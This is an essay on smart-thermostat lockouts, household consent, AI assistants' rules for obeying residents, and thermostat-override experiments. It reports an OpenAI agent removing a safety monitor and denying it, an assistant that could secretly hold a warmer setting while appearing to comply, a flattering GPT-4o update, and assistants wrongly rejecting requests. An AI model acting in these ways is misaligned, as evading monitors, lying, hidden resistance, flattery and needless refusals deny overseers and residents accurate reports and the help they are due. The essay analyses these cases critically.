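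In a few cases there may have been no agreement. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that Xcel had locked his thermostat although he had never joined or received a reward. Lisa Bledsoe's house in Greeley reached 80°F that day, and she paid $99 for a technician who found nothing wrong with her air conditioner. She wasn't in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined another Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on. She had agreed so long ago that she didn't recognise what was happening. A sentence on the thermostat or a text message could have saved her the $99.

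### People who signed nothing

One adult usually signs for a whole household. Tesla, which runs a home battery programme with Xcel, asks the person enrolling to confirm that they are the customer of record and have authority over the device. This establishes whom the company deals with, but it doesn't show that a partner, lodger or parent living in the same house has also agreed.

Elster came to see this as a general weakness of the Ulysses story. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that constitutions, often described as a society binding itself, may be a way for some people to bind others. A thermostat agreement can do the same within a household. The Minnesota terms require the customer to make a reasonable attempt to restrict other people's access to the thermostat. Xcel presumably wanted to prevent tampering, but a customer who took the clause literally would have to try to keep their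 family away from the controls.

This doesn't mean that every occupant has to sign. People in shared homes put up with each other's decisions about bills and broadband, and a housemate who has to spend an afternoon at 78°F can reasonably raise it with whoever enrolled. The signature is a much weaker justification when the heat could injure somebody. Slavkovik and colleagues would not let a user accept a danger on a bystander's behalf, and that limit should apply to an agreement signed last spring as much as to an order given today.

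After a household enrolls, an infant may be born or a healthy adult may become ill. Xcel already keeps track of some vulnerable customers. According to KOAA (2026), it gives people with medical devices advance notice of power shutoffs and offers those who qualify up to $10,000 towards a backup battery. The company could exempt the same people from lockouts, but that would still miss newborns, visiting grandparents and anyone who fell ill that morning, so households also need a way to report a problem during the event.

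### When the agreement should give way

A lockout with no way out prevents new information from changing the plan. Ulysses' crew had the same problem, because the wax that protected them from the Sirens would also have kept them from hearing him if he had noticed a rock ahead.

A customer should be released from the agreement only if something has happened that they didn't foresee when they agreed, and that would have led most people to refuse. A change of mind alone isn't enough, because then the promise would be worth nothing. Discomfort on a hot day doesn't qualify, since the utility paid the customer to accept it. A child's fever does, and so does an air conditioner too weak to keep the house below 85°F.

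Contract law suggests how to treat the cases in between. Courts rarely force people to carry out ordinary contracts and usually make them pay for the loss instead. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. A lockout is harsher because the device enforces the contract immediately, before anyone hears the customer's side.

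A utility could instead charge customers who leave an emergency event. Suppose a blackout costs people $10 for every kilowatt-hour they go without. If a house leaves a four-hour event and draws an extra kilowatt throughout, it uses 4 extra kilowatt-hours, so the charge would be $40. That is more than the $25 Xcel pays for a whole year, which suggests that customers either sell their right to override very cheaply or don't think they are selling it.

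The charge has two drawbacks. A rich household can easily pay $40, while a poor one may stay in a dangerously hot house to avoid it. And if too many people pay, the utility still has to cut somebody off. Releasing people at medical risk from the agreement for free solves most of the first problem. A lockout can still solve the second, but only in an emergency that would otherwise cause blackouts.

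Leaving the programme altogether should be simpler. In 2019 Xcel took back the $75 credit from customers who left within a year, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019). That seems fair for someone who joins in May and leaves in June. The Minnesota terms are harder on customers who accept a free thermostat, because Xcel owns the device for two years and can charge them for it and its installation if they leave before then. A household with a new baby might stay in the programme to avoid that bill.

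### Terms that could justify a lockout

A fair agreement would be short enough to read on a phone. It might say:

> On up to two days a year, if the regional grid coordinator declares an emergency, we may raise your thermostat by up to 4°F for up to four hours. You will not be able to change it back. When this starts, we will text every adult you have listed. The lock ends if your home reaches 82°F, or if you tell us the heat is putting someone there at risk.

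Colorado Springs Utilities already applies the limits of 4°F and four hours to its ordinary events. Guidehouse also recommended keeping events to four hours and considering a temperature threshold. The two days and the 82°F are only illustrations, and a doctor would be better placed than a utility to choose the temperature. If a shortage lasts longer than four hours, the utility can divide customers into groups and call on each group in turn. Brattle (2022), a consultancy that studied Xcel's Colorado programmes, found that staggering events this way helps only to a degree.

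The customer should accept the lockout separately from the rest of the programme, with no pre-ticked box, and should earn more for it. Someone who wants $25 a year for events they can leave could then choose that without the lockout. If few people choose the lockout after reading about it, earlier customers probably hadn't meaningfully agreed to it.

Before the first summer, the utility could run a one-hour trial on a warm afternoon. Customers would find out how the house feels and whether the text message arrives, and could still change their minds. Each spring, the utility should ask them to reconfirm the agreement. That would reach households with a new baby or an illness, as well as people like Bledsoe who joined a decade ago. Xcel's Minnesota terms let the company change them at any time, but a lockout needs the customer's consent to the rules in force.

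Some customers will lie about being at risk. If 10% of the 22,000 homes lied, the utility would lose about 2 of its 22 megawatts, and could plan for that by enrolling more homes. Demanding proof during the event would prevent some of the lying, but it would also leave a parent in a hot house looking for a medical certificate. It is better to grant the release at once and question a household later if it claims one at every event.

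These terms would resolve most of the difficulty on the hot afternoon. The event that ends at 7 pm is an ordinary one, so the resident can have 68°F by asking. If the coordinator had declared an emergency, the assistant could refuse to cool the house for the resident's comfort, and would remind them what they had agreed to and when the lock would end. It should also ask whether the heat is putting anyone at risk. If the resident mentions the parent upstairs, the assistant should turn on the cooling, even though the hall thermostat can't confirm that the bedroom is hot.

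## What AI developers' published rules tell an assistant to do

A company that builds a household assistant on a large language model inherits some decisions about when the assistant should obey, because the model's developer has already trained it to follow most instructions and question a few. Two developers have published long accounts of the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Amazon named Claude as one of the models behind its new Alexa when it announced the product in 2025.

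An assistant that followed either document would set the air conditioning to 68°F on an ordinary hot afternoon and perhaps mention the price. Both documents are therefore close to the first position, obeying and informing. They differ from it when someone other than the resident is in danger, and when the company that deploys the model wants something the resident doesn't.

### Whose instructions count

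OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI (2025) set out the ranking in the previous edition of the Spec, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it fundamentally unchanged in the new one. From the top, the levels are:

1. **Root.** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override.
2. **System.** Rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by type of user, for example by age.
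3. **Developer.** Instructions from a company that builds on the model.
4. **User.** Instructions from the person using the product.
5. **Guideline.** Defaults that give way even to hints from the context.

In a home, the thermostat maker is the developer and the resident is the user, so the model usually follows the maker if the two disagree. The rules don't list the utility among the parties that can instruct the model. Its demand response signal to raise the setpoint to 78°F would probably reach the model as data from a tool, which has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. The model therefore has to follow the signal only if the maker has told it to follow the utility.

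The list doesn't distinguish between residents either. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so if one adult asks for 68°F and another then asks for 76°F, the assistant sets the heat to 76°F, as it would be with a wall dial. A maker that wants a fairer system has to write its own rule about which residents can overrule others.

### When the instruction seems unwise for the user

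In the October edition, OpenAI describes two ways a capable model can fail its user. It can take instructions too literally, which wastes its abilities in situations the user didn't foresee. It can also "privately decide" what the user "'really' wants", which risks paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to overlooked facts or a chance to think, and to raise these considerations when appropriate, such as when someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But the model must not treat its forecast of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

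Sugden would probably approve of that last clause, since he doubts that anyone can find the preferences behind people's choices. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

OpenAI also limits how the model may use its memory of a household. Inferred preferences can never outrank an explicit instruction at the same level or above, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. A thermostat agent that has seen three months of 74°F must still accept an instruction to set 68°F. The model also shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. That would help the resident with a fever, whose request for one afternoon shouldn't become a new schedule.

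The ranking works less well when a resident wants to bind their own later choices. Suppose the resident told the assistant in May never to let them set the thermostat below 74°F at peak prices, whatever they said later. The order for 68°F in August would cancel that instruction, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. A model that followed the spirit of the earlier instruction might still remind the resident of what they said in May. To make the May instruction binding, the resident would have to ask the assistant's maker to turn it into a developer instruction.

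Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion with fewer rules. Under its constitution, Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing and respect their right to decide matters within their own lives. If somebody wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh the two and generally "err on the side of their autonomy", though it can voice a concern first. This applies to the resident who knows about the carbon monoxide and still wants the heater on, provided they live alone. But "generally" leaves room for Claude to refuse when the person could die within the hour, and careful readers could disagree about whether it should.

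Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules let a thermostat's maker predict what the model will do, but judgement works better in situations that nobody listed, such as a home with a long-haired dog or a parent asleep upstairs.

### When the instruction endangers somebody else

OpenAI's root rules are mostly prohibitions. In the 2025 edition they covered catastrophic risks, direct physical harm to people and breaking the law. In explaining the purpose of these rules, the new edition puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. Mowshowitz considers this a change for the worse. Below the fixed rules, the model should consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's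 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

These principles clearly rule out helping a landlord to freeze a tenant out of a flat. They are much less helpful in the case of the parent upstairs, because cooling and not cooling could both do harm. The 2025 edition says to "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict. That is sensible for a chatbot, which can decline to write something, but an assistant that does nothing at 4 pm leaves the parent in a room at 78°F or hotter.

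Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how vulnerable the people are, and whether they consented to the risk. The parent is vulnerable and hasn't consented to the risk, and Claude doesn't have the temperature reading, so it has good reason to ask about the bedroom before cooling the house or refusing to.

Strain on the grid is a different kind of harm, spread across many strangers, and the foreseeable effect of one house is very small. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also explains why the company does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. An assistant would be doing that if it withheld cooling to protect the grid without an instruction from its maker.

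OpenAI has also changed controlling and communicating side effects from a root rule to a user-level principle, so a resident can tell the assistant to disregard effects on the grid. Mowshowitz regrets this, though the answer he got from an AI model was that the change made little practical difference.

### When the company wants something the user does not

OpenAI gives developers considerable freedom. The 2025 edition of its Model Spec justifies this by arguing that companies which impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". That argument works for an app that people can delete in seconds, but it is much weaker for a thermostat screwed to the wall, particularly if a landlord chose it or the utility supplied it free on condition that the customer stays for two years.

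So a maker could instruct an OpenAI model to keep the house at 78°F until the event ends, and the model would normally comply. But OpenAI says it will not let people use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. An assistant that invented a grid emergency to keep thousands of customers from cooling their homes would surely break that rule. The model should also be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction.

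The resident may still not learn whose instruction caused the refusal. The rule about being explicit has an exception for privileged information, which can include a developer's private instructions. OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but it only encourages other companies to do the same. A resident could hear "I can't go below 78°F right now" from a thermostat and never find out that the utility had asked for the limit.

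Anthropic calls a company that deploys Claude an "operator" and asks Claude to treat an operator's instructions much as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information when a life is at risk. If an operator barred the assistant from lowering the temperature, the assistant would at least tell a resident that it can't do so, and the resident could walk to the thermostat or take an overheated parent somewhere cooler.

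Amazon and Google seem to have published nothing comparable about when their home assistants should question a resident's judgement. Their rules for device makers, described earlier, protect the home's security and the devices themselves, with measures such as Google's PIN for unlocking doors and Amazon's error code for settings that could damage equipment. The rules allow a thermostat maker to reject 68°F, but don't cover whether that temperature would be good for the residents.

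### Reading the rules at 4 pm

Small changes to the hot afternoon show where the two documents give an answer and where a designer would have to supply one.

| The situation at 4 pm | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The resident is alone and asks for 68°F | Set it, and mention the price if they may have overlooked it | The same |
| The parent is upstairs and the bedroom temperature is unknown | Open: the principles on harm point both ways | Open, but asking about the parent fits best |
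| The resident promised in May to stay at 74°F | The new order replaces the promise | Open: wellbeing and autonomy may conflict |
| The maker's instructions are to hold 78°F until 7 pm | Hold 78°F and be explicit about it | Hold 78°F, and tell the resident what it can't do |
| The same, and the parent is now confused from the heat | Preventing harm should prevail, though the wording is unclear | Give emergency advice at the very least |

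Even the first row leaves open whether the assistant should check before or after it acts. Mowshowitz reports that the model should check when it expects that a person might not endorse their request on reflection. Checking first keeps the resident waiting in a hot room, while acting first lets the assistant cool the room and mention the price. Under OpenAI's advice on context, the choice depends partly on the stakes. According to KIberblick, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when an action is unclear, sensitive or expensive. KIberblick's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed. An hour of extra cooling costs cents and the resident can reverse it, so acting first seems right. Leaving the utility's programme and forfeiting a $75 credit is closer to the case of the changed bank details, where the agent asks first.

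Almost anyone would ask about the bank details. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model, or a reader, what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The hot afternoon case is difficult because the stakes are usually low but sometimes very high, and an assistant in the hall can't tell which.

A spoken objection can also reveal private facts. OpenAI wants the model to consider who will receive what it writes or says, so a draft to a user's colleagues must not reveal a pregnancy she mentioned in an earlier conversation. If the assistant replied over a living-room speaker that 68°F might be bad for the parent's heart, every guest in the room would hear the diagnosis. The assistant could raise the concern without revealing it by asking, "Is everyone comfortable upstairs?"

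The last two rows of the table matter only if the thermostat accepts the assistant's commands. When the utility locks the thermostat directly, as Xcel did in 2022, even a model with excellent values can only explain the lock and help the resident report the danger.

### Resistance the user cannot see

Both companies accept that a model may sometimes decline an instruction, but they want it to do so openly. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to deliver a "lower-quality or watered-down result" while pretending to have done its best, and calls this dishonest. OpenAI's Spec lists honesty and transparency as one of its five values, and under its new section on oversight, the model should flag any disagreement with people's decisions.

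The practical reason for an assistant to object openly is that people can answer an objection only if they know about it. A resident who hears "I'd rather not, because the grid is short of power" can insist, explain about the fever or use the wall dial. If the assistant instead accepts the order and quietly holds 73°F, the resident will probably blame the air conditioner, as Lisa Bledsoe did during the Colorado lockout. Hidden resistance also makes the logs that designers rely on misleading, because accepted orders with no complaints suggest that the household is content.

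*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI disclosed the incident in October 2026. It suggests that asking a home assistant whether it secretly resists its users isn't enough for its maker to find out, though the agent worked outside the home and the incident is no evidence that any home assistant does this.

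A better test would be to ask the assistant for 68°F on two equally hot afternoons, one with a demand response event and one without, and compare the settings it sends to the air conditioner. Any difference it hasn't announced is hidden pushback. The thermostat's display should also get the setpoint directly from the device, not from the assistant, so that the resident can check the setting there.

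### What tests show

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec, so the published rules are weak evidence of how an assistant will behave. *Reject or Not?* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark from the appliance maker Midea, is the largest test specific to homes. It contains 11,913 text records of what smart-home assistants picked up from people and their surroundings, taken from manufacturers' logs of real use. Each record is labelled as something the assistant should accept or reject.

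Only 595 items, about 5%, are in the reject category. They include abuse, barking dogs, garbled speech, and people talking to each other. The largest group is 232 commands, about one in 50 of all items, that are clear but unreasonable, such as an order to set the air conditioner to 40°C (104°F).

An assistant following this benchmark would accept an order for 68°F at peak price, because it is a valid command that the air conditioner can carry out. Accepting a command doesn't mean obeying it, though. Men and colleagues treat the decision as a first filter, before the assistant works out what to do, and they label some commands for acceptance even though Midea's products can't yet perform them. A high score therefore shows that an assistant can tell commands from other sounds, such as a dog barking, but not whether it questions orders it should question.

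The two labels also leave out asking the user what they meant, which is the most useful response to a request for 40°C. Somebody who says "40" may have meant 24 or 14, or the water heater. Because rejections are so rare, an assistant that accepted everything would be right 95% of the time, so the score on each category matters far more than the overall score.

Midea's method includes keeping a record for each household of commands the assistant wrongly rejected, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. An assistant that objects to orders could usefully keep a similar record of its objections, so that a resident who has explained once that they sleep badly above 70°F doesn't have to explain it every night.

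Assistants already seem to reject requests by mistake often. Men and colleagues cite unnamed surveys in which leading assistants wrongly rejected between 1.8 and 3.4 requests a day. If those figures are even roughly right, residents hear far more mistaken rejections than principled objections, and will tend to take an objection for another error unless the assistant gives its reason.

*SpecEval* (2025), a more general test, checks 16 models from six developers against those developers' published behaviour rules and reports gaps in consistency. It also cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' feedback. An assistant trained this way might learn to praise a resident's choice of 68°F when it should mention the price.

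Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could undermine users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, more often on personal subjects such as relationships, and the potential for harm appeared to be increasing. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so a developer that judged its assistant by ratings alone could favour one that takes over users' decisions.

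Few of those conversations were probably about air conditioning, where the resident can feel the result and will notice within the hour if the advice was bad. The models tested by Pradhan and colleagues criticised users far more one-sidedly when the models disagreed with them, which raises the opposite worry, that an assistant will argue too hard. A test for household assistants would have to detect both faults. It could give the assistant the same order with different prices, hazards and people in the house, record which of the eight degrees of pushback it chose, and then have the resident insist.

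## Do user overrides correct the device or undo the user's own savings?

How hard an assistant should resist an order for 68°F depends partly on how often such orders are mistakes. If residents who override a thermostat mostly misunderstand the price or regret the change later, an assistant that questions them could save them money. If they are mostly fixing a schedule that doesn't suit the day, the questions will only keep them hot for longer. Two large randomised experiments recorded how people used thermostats designed to save energy. In California, users overrode the device nearly twice a day and saved no measurable energy. In Ontario, few users switched the energy-saving feature off, and their air conditioners ran far less when electricity was expensive.

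### One log entry, several explanations

Suppose a thermostat's log shows that somebody lowered the cooling setpoint from 78°F to 72°F at 4:10 pm. The resident may have thought the cheap rate still applied, a mistake the assistant could correct in one sentence. Or the resident may have come home two hours earlier than the schedule assumed, and the override corrected the schedule. Someone with irregular hours might turn the cooling on by hand every day. Or two residents might disagree about the temperature, and the log would show only that the setpoint changed.

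The hardest case is a resident who knows the price, wants the cool air and wishes the next morning that they had put up with the heat. On Sugden's view, the morning's preference is no more the resident's real preference than the earlier one.

A setting that nobody changes is just as hard to interpret. A household that leaves the thermostat at 78°F may be comfortable, may be out, or may believe, like some of the Delaware students, that the thermostat doesn't work.

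### A free thermostat in California

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) studied a Honeywell thermostat with a phone app by the software company Opower. In 2012 and early 2013, recruiters at malls, markets and festivals signed up 1,385 households that owned their homes and had central air conditioning. Opower and Honeywell offered a random half of them the thermostat with free professional installation, and 73% of that half ended up with one. The other half kept their old thermostats. Smart meters recorded every home's electricity use hourly and its gas use daily over 18 months.

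The device already had some mild pushback built in. When people chose setpoints, the app rated their choices for efficiency and compared them with those of similar households. If somebody made a temporary change that saved energy, the app asked whether to make it permanent. Opower meant these messages to nudge users towards more efficient choices, according to the *Smart Thermostat Field Assessment* published by PG&E, the local utility.

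Technical manuals that utilities use to justify subsidies predicted that homes like these would save 1.3% of their electricity and 4.0% of their gas. In homes that installed the thermostat, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The gas result is more informative than the electricity result because its margin of error excludes a 4.0% saving. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed analysis also rejects the prediction for electricity. But the standard error they report implies a range from a 3.9% fall in use to a 3.7% rise. A 1.3% saving is well inside that range, so the thermostat may have saved a little electricity without the experiment detecting it.

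The researchers also looked for savings at particular times and found few. The main exception was 18 days when the utility asked customers to conserve. Homes with the new thermostat used 4.0% less electricity on those days, although they seem to have lost some of that saving before the peak hours ended.

To explain the missing savings, Brandon and colleagues analyzed almost four million log entries from 372 of the homes, covering July 2012 to January 2013. Nearly everyone had programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. The average scheduled setpoint was about 79°F for cooling and 64°F for heating, which uses less energy than the 78°F and 68°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But users overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, and they generally chose a setting that used more energy.

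The logs did not label overrides, so the researchers counted any change in the first three seconds of a minute as scheduled and any other change as an override. About one manual change in 20 would fall in those three seconds by chance, so the true override rate may be slightly higher. The logs come mostly from autumn and winter, and about three quarters of the recorded overrides concerned heating, which makes the logs less useful for judging what people do on a hot afternoon.

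Brandon and colleagues conclude that people undid the benefits of their schedules when they felt uncomfortable. But their figures suggest that the typical override replaced an overambitious setting with an ordinary temperature. When people overrode the cooling, they chose 77.5°F on average, half a degree below the official recommendation. When they overrode the heating, they chose 67.5°F on average, which uses slightly less energy than the recommended setting. These averages combine different homes and hours, and some people certainly chose much more wasteful settings.

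Some overrides were almost certainly planned. A small number of households scheduled their heating at about 55°F in the morning, which in effect turned it off, and then turned it up at a different time each afternoon or evening. These changes appear in the log as overrides of more than 10°F in the wasteful direction. But a household that can't predict when it will be home probably uses less gas this way than it would by scheduling the heating to come on at the earliest time someone might return.

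Christopher Clapp, one of the economists, suggested to the journalist Sofia Quaglia that the app itself may have encouraged people to change the temperature, since they no longer had to get off the sofa to do it. If so, designers face a trade-off, because an easy override makes a default acceptable but also makes it easier to use more energy.

### Why the thrifty households don't settle it

Brandon and colleagues also checked whether the thermostat saved energy for people who used it as engineers expected. They sorted the northern Californian homes by how many setpoints each had scheduled. Homes above the median used 8% less gas than the homes without the new thermostat, and the 10% of homes with the most setpoints used 19% less. Those savings are close to what manufacturers advertise.

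The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, though it seems to show that the thermostat works if people use it properly. Households were offered the thermostat at random, but they chose how many setpoints to schedule. A couple with regular working hours and a strong wish to save money will probably schedule a lot of them, and might have turned the heating down that winter with any thermostat. A couple with a newborn will probably override a lot and burn more gas, whichever thermostat they have.

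One of the paper's own results shows how misleading this kind of sorting can be. The researchers had no usable logs for 179 of the northern households that were offered the device, so they put these in a separate category. These households used about 12% more gas than those never offered the device, a statistically significant difference. But 143 of the 179 never had the thermostat installed, so it can't have caused much of the gap. If sorting alone can produce a difference that large, it could also account for an 8% saving.

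The evidence that overrides erased the savings is weaker still. Households that overrode the device less than the median did not use detectably less gas than homes without it. The tenth that overrode it most used about 32% more, but that group was only a couple of dozen homes, which may have been unusual in many ways. Overrides could plausibly explain the missing savings, since they were frequent and mostly toward settings that use more energy, but the experiment did not test this because it did not randomly prevent or discourage them.

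### A price feature in Ontario

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studies homes that already had an ecobee smart thermostat. Most households in Ontario pay time-of-use prices, and in the summer of 2019 electricity cost most between 11 am and 5 pm on weekdays. That August, ecobee released a software update called eco+. One of its features cools the house before the expensive hours and then raises the setpoint by 1°F to 4°F during them.

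Users set a slider from 1 to 5 to control how far the device may depart from their schedule. The slider starts at 4. At 1, the price feature does nothing.

Ecobee invited a random group of customers to turn on eco+, by email and, for those with its app, by app notice. Blonz and colleagues analysed 2,133 thermostats with motion sensors, 1,319 in invited households and 814 in households that weren't invited. About 80% of the invited households enrolled in eco+. Only 367 of them turned on the price feature, which required them to name their electricity provider and confirm that they paid time-of-use prices. The researchers think many people didn't know the answers.

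Economists call this design random encouragement. It suits a product that researchers can offer but can't impose. Comparing the 367 households with everyone else would repeat the problem with the thrifty Californians, because people who know their electricity rate are probably unusual. Blonz and colleagues instead compared all the invited households with all the others, then scaled up the difference:

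1. During expensive hours, air conditioners in invited homes ran 1.73 minutes an hour less than in the other homes.
2. The invitation raised the share of homes using the price feature by about 24 percentage points, averaged over the period.
3. If the feature caused the whole difference, its effect in the homes that used it was 1.73 ÷ 0.24, or about 7.2 minutes an hour.

The result is the average effect on compliers, the households that turned the feature on because of the invitation. The full calculation gives a reduction of 7.28 minutes of cooling in a typical expensive hour, or 88% of the 8.25 minutes that air conditioners ran in the uninvited homes. The same method gives a setpoint increase of 1.68°F.

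The 88% estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 60% to a complete stop. It also depends on the assumption in the third step, that the invitation reduced cooling only through the price feature. Random invitations don't guarantee this, although Blonz and colleagues cite them in defense of the assumption. Another 701 invited households turned on eco+ without the price feature, and eco+ includes four other features. If any of those features reduced afternoon cooling in these households, the calculation would attribute the savings to homes using the price feature, and 88% would be too high. The 1.73-minute difference between invited and uninvited homes doesn't depend on the assumption.

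Blonz and colleagues estimate that a household saved only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, or C$20 to C$27 over a summer.

### Discomfort, overrides and the slider

The motion sensors let the researchers estimate discomfort as well as energy use. They defined discomfort as the difference between the indoor temperature and the household's preferred temperature, counted only in hours when a sensor detected somebody. For a household that prefers 72°F, an occupied hour at 74°F counts as two degrees of discomfort.

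By this measure, the price feature added only about 0.2°F of discomfort in the expensive hours. The increase occurred only in the third of homes most often occupied during the day, which were 0.5°F to 0.6°F further from their occupants' preferred temperature between 7 am and 7 pm. The other two thirds saved as much cooling with no detectable discomfort. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can be uncomfortable in an empty house, but people who came home in the evening also didn't find the house noticeably worse.

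The measure requires a figure for the temperature each household preferred. Blonz and colleagues used the household's average setpoint for the same weekday and hour in July, before the invitations went out. July is a reasonable baseline, but somebody may have chosen a July setpoint of 72°F carefully, or entered it two years ago and forgotten it. If people never really chose the setpoint, the measure may overstate how much comfort they lost when the house was warmer in August. It understates the loss if they were already putting up with a warm house in July to save money.

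During an override, setpoints in homes with the feature returned to about the level of homes without it, and the saving fell from 7.3 minutes of cooling an hour to 0.8, although the second figure is very imprecise. In data from the previous summer, indoor temperatures moved steadily further from what occupants preferred in the hour before an override, and sensors picked up more movement. Some people had evidently come home to a warm house, while others had been at home as it warmed. Both groups seem to have used the override as intended, to respond to heat.

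Blonz and colleagues describe overrides as infrequent, occurring on about 5% of summer days, which makes these households sound more passive than they were. The figure predates the invitations, so it doesn't measure how often people overrode the new feature. It also covers only 11 am to 5 pm and excludes days when someone had already set a manual hold by 10 am. Before the invitations, a manual hold was in force for about 20 minutes of the average daytime hour.

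Of 1,151 households enrolled in eco+, 72% still had their original slider setting the following January. A setting of 1 switched the price feature off; 100 households chose it at the start and left it there, and 76 moved to it later. Among the 318 households that changed their setting, 55% moved it down and 45% moved it up, choosing to give eco+ more control after trying it.

The 76 are weaker evidence of satisfaction. The weather had cooled by October, so most households had less than two months in which the feature could annoy them. The 1,151 also seem to include many homes that enrolled in eco+ without activating the price feature, so it could not have made their afternoons uncomfortably warm.

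### Why the two results differ

| | California, 2012–13 | Ontario, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Volunteers recruited in public places | ecobee owners who already shared their data with researchers |
| What was new | The whole thermostat | One software update |
| Comparison homes | Older thermostats | The same thermostat without the invitation |
| Electricity price | For over 90% of homes, rose with the total used | Rose at fixed hours |
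| Who wrote the energy-saving settings | The user | The software, with a slider that starts at 4 |
| Overrides counted | Any hour, warmer or cooler | 11 am to 5 pm, cooler only |
| Rate of overrides | 1.7 a day | 5% of days |
| Result | No detectable saving | 88% less cooling in expensive hours, among compliers |

Californians had a higher override rate than Ontarians, but most of the gap could come from how the researchers counted overrides. They included a Californian turning up the heating at 7 am on a winter morning, but not an Ontarian doing the same.

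Prices probably explain part of the difference in savings. Users of the Ontario feature paid more for electricity at certain hours, and they saved money by moving their cooling to other hours. Most of the Californians paid according to their total electricity use, so precooling a house at noon would have saved them nothing.

The source of the settings may matter more. The Californian thermostat saved energy only if its owner wrote a thrifty schedule and kept to it. In Ontario, the software made a new adjustment every weekday, starting from temperatures the household already used. A rise of 1.68°F from a familiar setting is easier to ignore than a schedule that sets the heating to 64°F.

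Neither group represents the public. The Californians had agreed to try a new thermostat when a stranger asked them. The Ontarians had owned theirs for at least a year, and the compliers among them had also accepted an invitation and knew how they paid for electricity. People who get the feature without asking for it may not leave it on as readily as the Ontario volunteers did. One American utility, DTE Energy, tells customers that their ecobee comes with eco+ "automatically enabled".

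### Four readings of the same logs

Someone who thinks an assistant should simply obey can accept both results. On that view, the Californians wanted particular temperatures at particular times, the new thermostat made those easier to get, and their bills barely changed. Brandon and colleagues wonder whether people value smart thermostats for something other than savings, such as coping with extreme weather. But old thermostats don't record temperatures, so the researchers couldn't compare the two groups' comfort. The overrides may have made people more comfortable than before, or only as comfortable as they had been with their old thermostats.

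The Ontario experiment is the best evidence so far for steering by defaults. The software made the adjustments automatically, users could turn it off with a tap, and most left it on. A designer who favours steering would also use overrides to improve the default. Google does this in Seasonal Savings, an opt-in programme that shifts a Nest thermostat's schedule by up to 2°F over three weeks and responds to any changes the user makes. But people can leave a slider at 4 out of inertia, just as they leave a thermostat at 76°F, so the low rate of switching off doesn't show that 4 was the right default.

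These experiments give limited support to people who want assistants to object. Most of the Californian overrides used more energy, but that doesn't make them mistakes. The app's comparisons and ratings were already a form of pushback, and they did not produce savings. The sums involved are also small. By a rough calculation from the Ontario estimates, an override in a home with the price feature was associated with about 17 extra minutes of cooling an hour, which cost the household 8 to 10 Canadian cents. Even slight irritation at an objection could easily outweigh that expense. Neither experiment involved danger to anyone, so neither weakens the case for objecting over a leaking heater.

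Most of the Californians chose their first setpoint on the day of installation, before they knew how 64°F would feel in January, and nobody had told them that the schedule was a commitment. Their 1.7 overrides a day are therefore a weak argument for precommitment. The ecobee slider is closer to an agreement, because users decide in advance how much control to give up. But they could still override it at any moment, so their willingness to leave it at 4 doesn't show that they would have accepted a lockout.

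The evidence favours treating an override as a correction until something shows otherwise. People in Ontario overrode the device when their homes had become warm. The Californians' overrides ended, on average, near the temperatures the government recommends. Neither experiment looked for overrides that users would have taken back, so the share of overrides that are mistakes remains unknown.

### An experiment to tell mistakes from preferences

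A further experiment could measure that share directly. It would use an assistant that always carries out the override at once, so that nobody has to sit in the heat for the sake of research. After each override during expensive hours, the software would pick one of three responses at random:

- It says nothing.
- It says something neutral, such as "The cooling is now set to 72 degrees."
- It says what the change will cost per hour and when the price will fall, in a sentence of about the same length.

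The researchers would then count how many people reverse the change within 15 minutes. The neutral sentence serves as a control, since some people may change the setting back just because the assistant spoke. If 4% reverse after the neutral sentence and 9% after hearing the price, about 5% of overrides came from people who would have chosen differently had they known the price. Researchers could test other misunderstandings the same way, such as the belief that setting the thermostat to 60°F cools a house faster than setting it to 72°F.

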